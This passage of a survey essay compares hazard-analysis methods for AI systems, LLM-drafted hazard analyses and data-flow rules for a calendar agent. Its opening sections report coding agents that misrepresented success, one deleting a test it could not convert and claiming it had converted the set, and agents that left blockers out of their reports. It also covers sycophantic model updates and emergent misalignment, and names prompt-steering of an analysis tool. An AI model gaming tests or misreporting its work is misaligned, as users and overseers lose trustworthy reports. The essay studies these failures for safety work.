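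The rate in ordinary use appears to be much lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies AI behaviour, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. In one, the agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then said it had converted the set. The two figures are hard to compare because the 2% covers only severe cases, while the file reviews gave agents a kind of task that makes skipping work more likely.

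OpenAI describes Astra as a model "for your hardest projects" and Sol as one for "everyday work", which gives an analyst almost nothing to negate. The earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is more useful because it has a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, with one test about coding and one about a broken search tool. By 7 October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also listed a test called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI had therefore stated the intended behaviour and named tests for it before it released GPT-6.2.

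### Teams that check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that used the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

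No program could both stay within the budget and catch nearly all the sepsis cases, so the experiment measured which goal the agents gave up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 patients, so even a perfect program would have missed half the cases. Catching 27 of the 28 would have cost at least $1,445 per patient.

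In each team, a manager split the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. A second task, with the same kind of conflict, was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. The table shows how far the basic team fell behind a single agent on safety, meaning the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

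| Anthropic model | Sepsis (percentage points) | News (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

A language model then read the agents' transcripts to see whether anyone had run the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. On the sepsis task, teams did each of these less often than single agents. On average, some agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of the basic teams' runs. When Srinivasan and colleagues took these behaviours into account, the single agents' average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. They caution that this doesn't prove the behaviours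 caused the difference, because they observed the behaviours and didn't assign them. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the advantage, and the result could have been due to chance.

The intended function is clearer here than in the other three cases, since every run began with a written task and two numerical goals.

### The three methods applied to the four failures

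The table below shows the results of applying each method as literally as possible to what the developers said they intended. An entry is specific enough if a tester could write a test from it without having to think of the failure themselves.

| Failure | Method | Entry | Specific enough for a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Misuse cases | None | No entry |
| Flattery | Guide words | MORE with "supportive": the assistant is too supportive | No, because nothing says how much is too much |
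| Flattery | STPA | OpenAI releases an update when users like answers that are bad for them | Yes: check whether highly rated answers endorse harmful decisions |
| Emergent misalignment | Misuse cases | None for the wider change, only for a customer who wants insecure code | No entry |
| Emergent misalignment | Guide words | AS WELL AS with the training: something else about the model changes too | Only as a reason to repeat general tests |
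| Emergent misalignment | STPA | The developer releases the model when its behaviour outside the task has become unsafe | Only as a reason to repeat general tests |
| Missing obstacles | Misuse cases | None | No entry |
| Missing obstacles | Guide words | PART OF with the report: it leaves out something that blocked the work | Yes: remove a file the agent needs and read its report |
| Missing obstacles | STPA | The user accepts the work because the agent's feedback omits a problem | Yes: the same test |
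| Teams that check less | Misuse cases | None | No entry |
| Teams that check less | Guide words | LESS with the share of cases caught: the program misses too many | Yes for the missed cases, no for the lack of checking |
| Teams that check less | STPA | The manager doesn't order a test of the whole program | Yes: see whether any agent runs the program on patient records |

This illustration was made with hindsight, so it can't show what a team would have written at the time. Someone who knows what happened can easily choose the loss, or the part of the system, that leads to the right entry. The STPA entry for flattery appears only if the analyst includes OpenAI's training and release decisions in the control structure. An analyst who looked only at the conversation between a user and the assistant would get something like "the assistant endorses a bad decision", which is no more useful than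 "too supportive".

### Failures of kind and failures of specificity

A method fails in kind when it has no row for what went wrong, and in specificity when the row is too general to act on. Analysts need another method to fix the first problem, but they can fix the second by doing more work with the same method.

None of the four failures is the kind that misuse cases are designed to find, because nobody involved was trying to cause harm. An analyst could extend the method to cover careless users, or treat an "over-eager assistant" as the attacker, but only after suspecting the problem. OpenAI's experience suggests that real safety testing can have the same gap. OpenAI said that in April 2025 the safety tests that could stop a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". The company also tested answers to questions about topics such as suicide and health,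 but it had no pre-release test for flattery.

For flattery, guide words produce deviations that are too vague to test, such as "too supportive". A tester could make this one specific by imagining a user who wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine and asks for encouragement, but would need to know that people bring such decisions to the assistant. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier.

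A vague entry can still be useful. Someone who writes "something else about the model changes too" doesn't need to guess what will change, because the obvious response is to repeat every available safety test after fine-tuning. Those tests might well reveal emergent misalignment. But the effect shows up on some questions and not others, so a short test could happen to include only questions the model still answers well.

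HAZOP can find the sepsis teams' failure but miss its cause. The task was to write a program that catches sepsis cases, so the guide word LESS gives "too few cases caught". Nobody was told to test the whole program, so the task description contained no such check for the guide word NO to remove. In STPA, the analyst draws the manager and the eight coders and can see that each coder is responsible for one part but nobody is responsible for the result. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap when they looked for who was responsible for safety duties in AI companies.

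Even a specific entry may not lead to a remedy that works. Srinivasan and colleagues found that having the coders review one another's work, a natural response to a team that checks too little, did not reliably close the gap. They tried several forms of review, including some that told reviewers to focus on safety. The most reliable arrangement combined a written safety specification with a coder who had the authority to fix any part of the program. On the news task, an analyst who stopped at this entry would have missed most of the problem, because a lack of checking explained little of it.

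OpenAI's two failures also had a cause unrelated to how hazards are listed, so a better list would probably have changed little in either case. Before the GPT-4o update, the company had a written rule against flattery, had discussed the risk internally and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But it hadn't turned any of this into a test that a new version had to pass. Before GPT-6.2, it did have tests for misleading reports. It published the results and released the models with some extra instructions in Codex.

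### Risk lists compared with reported incidents

Four failures chosen because they were well documented can't show how often each kind of gap occurs. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined a larger sample of 499 publicly reported incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. They started with existing lists of harms and causes, then sorted the incidents by hand and revised the lists where an incident didn't fit.

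The lists of harms in the earlier work that was reviewed included all but one of the 41 harms in the final version. The exception was "overburdening ecosystems", as when a magazine closes its submissions page because its editors can't cope with the number of machine-written stories.

The starting list of causes did much worse. It came from a study of engineering failures, so Li and colleagues had to add causes that lie in how people use a system. These added causes were involved in 301 of the 499 incidents. A team relying on the starting list would have had no entry for deliberate misuse, the most common cause of reported harm, which accounted for 198 incidents, or about 40%. The model stating falsehoods as fact accounted for 56.

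Misuse cases found none of the four failures above because none involved an attacker, but they would have suited many of the incidents in this larger set, such as criminals imitating an executive's voice to steal money. Which method looks best can therefore depend on the choice of incidents. Velázquez and colleagues, whose study Li and colleagues summarise, analysed 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that most harm was not malicious and fell on the person using the system. Among the incidents with generative AI, most of the harm fell on people who hadn't used it. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the technology, but differences in method may also contribute, because Velázquez and colleagues used a language model to sort their incidents.

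The near-complete list of harms is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. One of the earlier lists had been tested on publicly reported incidents, and some of the 499 incidents date from 2019 and 2020, several years before the lists, so the lists can't have predicted them. The categories are also so broad that "impersonation" covers both a fake executive and a fake politician, for which a developer would need different tests.

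Li and colleagues attributed only six incidents to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use. This low count is weak evidence that developers foresee nearly everything, because people who work from public reports can seldom tell what a developer had anticipated. The incident databases record single events, so they are likely to miss harm that builds up slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. They also probably over-represent deepfakes, which attract reporters, and under-represent faults that companies find in their own testing and have little reason to publicise.

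### A fair test

In a fair test, analysts would finish their lists before a system's release, and other people would score those lists against what happened later. It could work like this:

1. Several teams receive the same documents about an unreleased system and the same number of hours. Chance decides which method each team uses.
2. Each team deposits a dated copy of its list with an outside body.
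3. A year after the release, people who haven't seen the lists collect the incidents.
4. Judges who don't know which method produced which list decide whether it has an entry for each incident. A tester then tries to write a test from that entry alone, and runs it on the version that was released.

Scoring entries and tests separately would distinguish failures of kind, where no entry covers the incident, from failures of specificity, where an entry covers it but doesn't lead to a successful test. Suppose there are 20 incidents. One method produces 400 entries, which cover 16 of the incidents but lead to successful tests for only four. Another produces 80 entries, which cover 12 incidents and lead to successful tests for nine. The longer list has four failures of kind and 12 of specificity, while the shorter list has eight and three. A company with limited time would be better off with the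 shorter list, because it has fewer entries to work through and leads to successful tests for more incidents.

The main difficulty is that developers who read a list of hazards may fix them, which prevents the incidents that would have shown the list was right. Hiding the lists from the developers would solve this, but it would be hard to defend if a list described a serious danger. A better option is to keep a copy of the system as it was before any fixes and run the tests on that.

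Experiments could give an answer sooner. Before anyone ran the sepsis teams, analysts could have read a description of the manager, the eight coders and the two goals, and written down what they expected to go wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model, so judges could have scored the predictions against the results without waiting a year or relying on newspapers. Leveson describes a similar test, in which analysts used STPA to find the cause of an accident they hadn't heard of, but that accident had already happened and somebody had to choose it.

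## Using language models to run the hazard analysis

HAZOP and STPA break the search for hazards into many small questions, such as whether a late notice could cause harm. Even a modest system raises more of these questions than a team has time to answer. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) call HAZOP highly labour-intensive because experts have to discuss the deviations at length and document them by hand. A language model can answer hundreds of these questions in minutes, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues expect models to suit this repetitive, rule-based work.

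The time saved is worthwhile only if the model's answers are good and people still look for hazards it missed. Most experiments so far have tested the quality of the answers.

### Early experiments with ChatGPT

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3) 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. Each question combined a command with one of STPA's phrases. For example, they asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could make the water leave the tank at more than 90°C. ChatGPT correctly said no, but it also said that the valve has no effect on the temperature, which is wrong because the valve lets in cooler water.

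The two researchers, who scored the answers themselves, found something correct and useful in 64% of them and something incorrect in 59%. The share of incorrect words rose from about 11% for the simplest heater to about 36% for the most complex, where an analyst would most need help.

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025), Qi, Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of using ChatGPT for STPA on a car's emergency brakes and a system for managing electricity demand, both of which human experts had already analysed. When they asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some of the experts'. When they asked for one step at a time, it found all of the experts' and more. The lists were longest when people worked through each answer before asking the next question.

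These results don't show how much ChatGPT contributed, because the people in the most successful arrangement added their own knowledge. The experts' analyses had also been published, so ChatGPT might have been trained on them.

Wording the questions in STPA's terms raised the proportion of correct entries by about nine percentage points over plain questions. But these questions produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per command than a general prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert.

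### Worksheets that look right

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments, and compared their HAZOP worksheets with an expert's. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A worksheet can resemble an expert's and still be wrong, because HAZOP entries use much the same words everywhere. A typical entry is "no flow because a valve is closed", which makes no sense for a pipe that has no valve. Most of the safeguards the models suggested were procedures for people to follow, and few were changes to the plant.

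Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out STPA and FRAM, the method for studying how ordinary variations in work combine. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up its own earlier answers. Failing to follow up is a serious fault in STPA because each step depends on the one before. If a model lists privacy as a loss but ignores it in later steps, the analysis will miss the calendar agent's leak.

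More careful prompting might help. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) split the analysis of a portable water production system into several prompts with worked examples. System experts then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The paper treats the model as an aid to the early stages of a HAZOP, not a replacement for the team.

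The largest test with recent models is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,000 cases from hazard analyses in the car industry and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of them. Every case concerns the same malfunction, a car that drives forward when it shouldn't, and the prompt names it. The test therefore measures how well a model works out the consequences of a malfunction, not whether it would have thought of the malfunction.

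The models were good at identifying who was at risk. But the best model scored only 0.2 out of 1 for how closely its chain of events matched the experts', often because it left out details such as a bend or a slippery road. The scores may be a little too low, because in one example the experts' answer mentions a downhill road that isn't in the scenario printed beside it.

The models also had to rate each case for severity, exposure and how easily a driver could avoid the harm. These ratings determine a safety level, from QM, where ordinary quality management is enough, through A to D. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common levels equal weight. A handful of simple rules scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The most dangerous mistake was to rate a level A, B or C case as QM. The models did this in 15% of such cases,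 and in 41% when asked to write out their reasoning first.

Tests on hostile use have been smaller but more encouraging. In *Towards Leveraging LLMs to Generate Abstract Penetration Test Cases from Software Architecture* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro read descriptions of a system's design and suggested attacks for testers to try. Experts rated up to 93% of the suggestions useful and up to 86% correct, though the test covered only five weaknesses, all about who may access what. *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (2026) used five models to write requirements for a network where people practise cyberattacks and defence. The researchers merged 84 suggestions into 27 requirements, which five experts rated highly on most criteria but lowest on how testable they were. Such ratings don't show which attacks the models left out.

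### A trail guide with 1,159 hazards

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose that developers use a model to explore widely but make the important decisions themselves. They tried this with GPT-4o on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The model suggested stakeholders, what each one values, and the losses and hazards that follow. For 20 stakeholders, it produced 145 losses and 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2.

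People chose which stakeholders to analyse, supervised the merging of the 1,159 hazards into 50, selected three of these to pursue, and judged which of the suggested safeguards were practical. They then used the model to look for flaws in the safeguards they had chosen. One of these safeguards was a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot. The analysis suggested that an operator might stop checking the dashboard after too many alerts, so the developers would need a procedure for removing false alarms and someone to check in with the operator each month.

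Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated some of the hazards without the language model, such as the chatbot sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. But some of the 50 are not hazards in STPA's sense, which are states that lead to a loss. "System lacks a centralized dashboard", for example, describes a missing solution. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about ten hazards, partly to keep an analysis manageable, and Hong and colleagues report that their analysis quickly became unmanageable without technical support. Hong and colleagues also warn that developers may rely on the model too much.

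Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* also rejects asking a model for a list of hazards in a single request, because the output is often inconsistently structured and hard to trace.

### The competence shadow

An analyst who reads a model's list first may find less than she would have found alone. *The Competence Shadow*, by the independent researcher Umair Siddique, gives this effect its name and tries to calculate its size. The calculation assumes four effects on somebody who reviews a model's list:

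- The model's categories make some hazards harder to think of, leaving 80% within reach.
- Checking the model's entries takes up most of the work, leaving 30% of the effort for finding new hazards.
- The analyst doubts any finding that the model's list lacks, and keeps 70% of them.
- Managers see how fast the model is and cut the time for the analysis to 60%.

Multiplying these gives s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10, so the analyst keeps only a tenth of her usual ability to find what the model missed. If the model finds a share m of the hazards and the analyst would find a share h alone, together they find

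m + (1 − m) × s × h.

Siddique sets m at 0.65 and h at 0.85, which gives a result of 0.68. The analyst and the model together therefore find 17 percentage points less than the analyst would alone.

Siddique compares this figure with those for other arrangements, but mainly compares one reviewer (68%) with three analysts working separately from the model (88%). The table fills in the missing cases using the same formulas.

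| Arrangement | Analysts | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst works without a model | 1 | 85% |
| Analysts review the model's list | 1 | 68% |
| Analysts review the model's list | 3 | 73% |
| Analysts and the model work separately, then merge their lists | 1 | 84% |
| Analysts and the model work separately, then merge their lists | 3 | 88% |
| The analyst finishes a list, then asks the model for gaps | 1 | 90% |

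With equal numbers of people, working separately beats reviewing by about 15 points. The other comparisons are less reliable. In the formula, adding a model's findings to an analyst's reduces the total from 85% to 84%, which is impossible. This happens because the formula deducts 12 points for blind spots that the analysts and the model share, but makes no such deduction for the analyst working alone. The 90% figure leaves out time pressure, which Siddique says still applies. If managers cut that analyst's time by 15%, the formula gives 81%.

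The paper also says that reviewing does no harm if the model finds at least 74% of the hazards. Its own formula gives a threshold of about 84%, since a model that found 74% would bring the total to only 76%.

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured any of the four effects in safety engineering. The conclusion depends on how large they are. With a model that finds 65% of the hazards, reviewing its list is better than working alone if the analyst keeps more than about two-thirds of her ability.

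Evidence from other kinds of work makes some loss likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels they believed an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort. *The Competence Shadow* cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people who rely on automated aids also overlook problems the aid didn't flag, the kind of error that matters most here.

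A model's suggestions can also help analysts think of more risks. In *Privy* (2025), practitioners used a tool to list the privacy risks of planned AI products, and the model's suggestions improved the quality of their assessments. After reading some of them, one participant thought of another risk, that a user might hide something from one group and forget that other people could pass it on. ChatGPT's step-by-step answers helped analysts working with Qi and colleagues find more than experts had in their published analysis.

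### The model as a second analyst

The competence shadow argument concerns the order of the work, so a team can avoid much of the shadow by finishing its own list of hazards before using a model. For the calendar agent, the team could write its list, then give a model the same design documents without the list. Somebody would then merge the two lists.

Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* supports this order, because people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it. Some participants in *Privy* had the same idea. One made their own list of risks first, "just making sure that doesn't create bias in my head".

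A language model can be useful as a second analyst even if it is often wrong. If only a third of its scenarios are valid, somebody has to read three on average to find a valid one, but that one may be a hazard that nobody on the team considered. The hazards the model misses also do less damage than they would if it were the only analyst, because the team makes its own list independently.

The team could instead show the model its list and ask what is missing. This avoids many duplicates, but the model may stick to the team's way of dividing up the system. For example, if the team treated the calendar program as a passive store of data, the model might do so too.

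### STPA applied to the tool itself

A tool that drafts hazard analyses can cause harm by misleading the engineers who use it, so Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to their own tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*. The tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the language model must fill in each entry or explain why the combination doesn't apply. The model can't skip an entry, but it can still fill one in badly.

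The controllers in the analysis include the language model, the automatic checks on its output and the engineer on call. The table lists the hazards from the analysis and the rule that addresses each one.

| Hazard | Rule |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a record of a request to the model | Log every request |
| Parts of the analysis come from different versions of the model | Record the exact version |
| The tool's standing instructions change between runs | Record which instructions applied |
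| Two models seem to disagree because they label the same thing differently | Compare entries by meaning |
| Somebody emails a report that has failed the checks | Block it unless an engineer gives a written reason |
| Somebody alters the system description to steer the analysis | Treat the description as data, not as instructions |

Two further rules require a record of each run's settings and limit how much confidential text the tool stores.

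Tetteh and colleagues then had the tool analyse its own design, to see whether it would produce the eight rules. Its output matched all eight with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, but only three with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that the model's ability is the limiting factor. But the experiment is poor evidence that a model would produce the rules unaided, because the tool's instructions already contained them and matches were identified by keyword search. The GPT pair matched six rules in a run without any such instructions. With the rules in the instructions, the same pair matched none when it analysed three hardware systems, so the models weren't simply repeating the rules everywhere.

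The eight rules mostly make it possible to reconstruct what the tool did. None of them addresses the competence shadow, even though the tool has a mode in which the engineer reviews the model's entries after every step. The model does have separate instructions to invite challenges from the engineer.

The choice of model also had a large effect on the number of unsafe control actions listed. For the same three hardware systems, GPT-4o averaged 45 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. No practising safety engineers have scored the analyses, so it is unclear whether the longer list is more thorough. At five minutes each, checking 183 entries would take more than 15 hours.

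### Analysing a system built on a similar model

Language models can list many known hazards of AI tools, but a model that analyses a similar model may share its blind spots. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to draft loss scenarios for an AI coding agent, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

Suppose the same model runs the calendar agent and analyses it for hazards. The agent mentioned the clinic because it treated giving a reason for the change as helpful. As the analyst, the model might make the same judgement and list only late or missing notices as hazards. It might also do better, because judging an email is a different task from writing one, and a prompt about private details could lead it to notice what it overlooked as the agent.

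The closest evidence is about using language models to score answers rather than to find hazards. Wu and colleagues used one Qwen model to score the answers of two others, and had GPT-5.5 score them too, to check for favouritism. The two judges agreed with human experts almost equally well. But each judge could compare the answers with the experts' answer, which someone looking for unknown hazards would not have.

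Qi and colleagues expect models to help most with risks that are widely documented but that a particular team has overlooked. They expect models to help less with risks too new to be widely known, such as those arising from AI. *ARGOS* criticizes existing tools for still assuming a fixed list of functions, so using models does not solve the problem of the chat assistant either.

Adding more models may not help much. In Siddique's calculation for three analysts and a model working separately, shared blind spots account for nearly all of the 12% of hazards still missed, so a fourth analyst would find almost none of them. The overlap that reduced five models' 84 security requirements to 27 could come from similar training, as it can with two teams of people.

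A model from another company may have different blind spots, though it has probably learned from much of the same text. The agent's actual behaviour provides more independent evidence. If volunteers let the agent manage copies of their real calendars, some of the calendars would contain medical appointments. People reading the emails it drafted could notice if it disclosed those appointments, even if nobody had listed that hazard.

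## Turning a negative requirement into an enforced rule

Once a team knows that the calendar agent might reveal a medical appointment, it can forbid this in the agent's instructions, but the language model might still misjudge what is private. Doshi and colleagues want a guarantee, so they turn this prohibition into a rule that ordinary software can check whenever the agent tries to use a tool.

### From a sentence to a data-flow rule

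Their privacy requirement keeps private information, such as a personal reason for the change, out of notices unless the user has authorised it. A program can't apply this directly because it has no test for "personal reason". Doshi and colleagues therefore restate the requirement in terms of where data comes from and who receives it:

- The details of an event are private from anyone who isn't attending it.
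- Anything derived from private information is at least as private.
- Users can confirm how private something is.
- An email must not contain data that is private from its recipient.

This kind of rule comes from information flow control, a security technique in which software labels data and tracks the labels as the data moves. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a very similar rule, under which an agent may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

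A label can be a list of permitted readers. The clinic appointment's list contains only the user, while the meeting's contains the user and Bob. Text that draws on both events may go only to people on both lists, so only the user may receive it. The software would therefore block even an email telling Bob that the user "has to see a doctor", which a filter for repeated words would miss.

Software usually can't tell which parts of its input a language model has used. The agent reads the whole calendar before it writes anything, so a cautious system has to treat every later sentence as derived from every event, and would block even "The meeting is now at three". *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* acknowledges that labels can quickly become too restrictive in this way, and describes designs that keep untrusted data away from the planning model. For the calendar agent, Doshi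 and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

Hiding them doesn't solve the whole problem. The agent chose three o'clock because the user was free then, so the new time is derived from the rest of the calendar. Read strictly, the second part of the rule would stop the agent from telling Bob when to come. Somebody has to deliberately release that one fact, which security engineers call declassifying it. The user's approval of the move could count as the release if it covers only the new time.

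The restated rule also covers less than the original requirement. If the user types "move it, I've got chemotherapy", the rule doesn't protect the reason, because it isn't a detail of any event. The rule also applies only to emails, so it wouldn't stop the agent from copying a private appointment into the description of a shared event. Developers can find such gaps by comparing the finished rule with the original requirement.

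### Block, require, allow and ask

Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four kinds, according to what the software does when the agent tries to use a tool.

| Kind of rule | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the action | Private data is about to go into an email |
| Require | Insists on an action | Each attendee must get one email after a change |
| Allow | Lets the action through without asking the user | The agent sends each attendee a first notice after a change |
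| Ask | Waits for the user's decision | An email might contain private information |

Developers can choose how strict to make these rules. The most conservative option that Doshi and colleagues mention is to block all email once the agent has listed the user's events. This prevents leaks by email, but it conflicts with the rule that the agent must email a notice after moving a meeting. The agent has to list the events to find a clash, so it could obey both rules only by never moving anything.

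A rule that requires an action is harder to enforce than one that forbids it. Software that intercepts the agent's actions can stop an email, but it can't make the model write one. If the agent moves a meeting and then stops without telling the attendees, there is no further action to intercept. To enforce the rule, the software would need a timer and a standard notice it could send itself.

Asking the user works best when it is rare. Doshi et al. suggest that the agent could ask before emailing outsiders but not before emailing colleagues. That setting alone would not have prevented the original leak, because Bob is a colleague.

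### The labels that tools must carry

The software can apply these rules only if it knows what each tool does and how sensitive its data is. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. According to Doshi and colleagues, MCP has only a few optional labels and advises developers to treat tools as untrusted. They propose making at least three labels compulsory:

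- what the tool can do, such as read, write or run programs
- whether its data is confidential
- whether its output is verified or untrusted

With these labels, the software could block private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world. A label can also be "unsure", in which case the software could ask the user a question.

A company can probably rely on the labels of tools it built itself. On an open market, a careless or dishonest supplier could mark a tool as harmless when it isn't. Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted suppliers or requiring somebody to certify the labels first.

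### What the Alloy check proves

To test the design, Doshi and colleagues described it in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in formal logic. Their model contains the agent's steps, its tools and the labelled messages between them. They defined a leak as private data reaching a tool not authorised to receive it. Alloy's analyser then checked every possible run, up to a fixed size, for leaks.

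The analyser quickly found a violation without the rules, but found none once the rules and the user's confirmations were in place. It also found that useful runs were still possible, such as moving an event and notifying the participants without revealing anything private. This matters because a design that blocked every action would also have no violations.

The check proves that no run of the model within the chosen limits contains a leak. If the limit were ten steps, for example, the check would miss a leak that took eleven. A bigger concern is whether the real agent matches the model. The proof assumes that the labels are correct, that every action passes through the checking software and that this software applies the rules properly. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software when they published the design.

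*APPA* (2026) describes a similar system and states what must be trustworthy for its guarantees to hold: the checking engine, the tool descriptions, the sources of permission and the programs that clean or convert data. The language model isn't on the list, because the guarantees are supposed to hold whatever it outputs. *APPA* also allows for tools with incomplete labels.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* is more pessimistic, and argues that the guarantees formal methods give for ordinary software are "fundamentally unattainable" for language models because their behaviour isn't deterministic. This may well be true of the model itself, but a guarantee about who receives the calendar agent's data can rest on the ordinary software around the model.

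### Requirements about meaning

A data-flow rule can't enforce "The chat assistant must not encourage self-harm", because the assistant's answer goes to the person who asked for it and need not contain anything secret. Whether the answer is harmful depends on what it means to that person. "You won't have to put up with this much longer" might comfort a student in exam week, but it could be dangerous to say to somebody who has been talking about suicide.

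Enforcing this requirement takes a judgement about meaning. People can't read every conversation before the assistant replies, so the model itself or another model usually makes that judgement, and either can be wrong. Developers can still guarantee smaller things. For instance, ordinary software can display a helpline number every time a classifier detects a user in crisis, although the classifier can still make mistakes.

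### The EU ban on nudification apps

Lawmakers face the same problem when they write a negative requirement. An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

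The ban appears in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. It first prohibits supplying or using a system that generates such material, but a later paragraph narrows this. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce the material. A provider also breaks it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from the system without major technical changes, and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse. A person or business using a system breaks the ban only by using it to produce the material, so generating an image by accident doesn't count.

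Under the regulation's introductory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Neither that passage nor the article gives a percentage. The absolute prohibition has become a duty to take good precautions, which a provider can fulfil. Before the EU adopted the text, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued for a limit of this kind. It warned that a ban could overreach, particularly for open-source AI, and argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems.

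The regulation also makes some of the forbidden content easier to recognise. It lists the body parts that count as intimate, excludes cartoonish pictures and permits edits that don't increase exposure, such as changing the background. A filter can detect a realistic nude, but it can't detect whether the person consented, because consent isn't visible in an image. Providers whose systems are meant to create intimate images of real people therefore need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

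### Training, system prompts and filters

The regulation's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse, designing safer prompts and filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Developers of a chat assistant can use the same safeguards to enforce a rule about self-harm.

A prohibition learned in training stays with the model wherever it is used, including in products whose makers write their own instructions. But developers can't read the prohibition like a line of code, and correcting it means training the model again. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also try to train the prohibition away.

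A system prompt is much quicker to change. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that both models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt on its website, claude.ai, but a business that connects to the models directly doesn't automatically get those instructions. In July, Anthropic found that its next model, Claude Opus 5, handled harmful requests better with the website's safety instructions than without a system prompt.

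Filters are separate programs that can stop a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. An output filter can examine the actual answer, which an input filter has to predict, but how the user will use that answer may still be unclear. Gutfraind and Bier recommend several filters of different types, so that one may catch what another misses. This helps most when the filters make different mistakes. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful answers independently, together they miss 1%, but if the same wording gets past both, they may still miss nearly 10%.

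### How reliably models obey

Bans on particular words are the easiest to measure, because a program can check the result. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested small open models on the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. The models avoided the forbidden words only 25% to 34% of the time when they weren't given them. With the ban in force, the best results were 98.5% for Google's Gemma 3 4B and 92.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy fell to 72.2% in one test without reasoning.

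*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) investigated why such bans fail, using 2,500 prompts that each forbade a single word. On average, models broke the ban more often when they were already likely to answer with the forbidden word. The instruction made the word less likely when models obeyed it, but had much less effect, or none, when they didn't. The study doesn't claim that this holds for all models. If it holds for the calendar agent, a prompt that forbids giving reasons will be least reliable when the agent would otherwise be most likely to give one.

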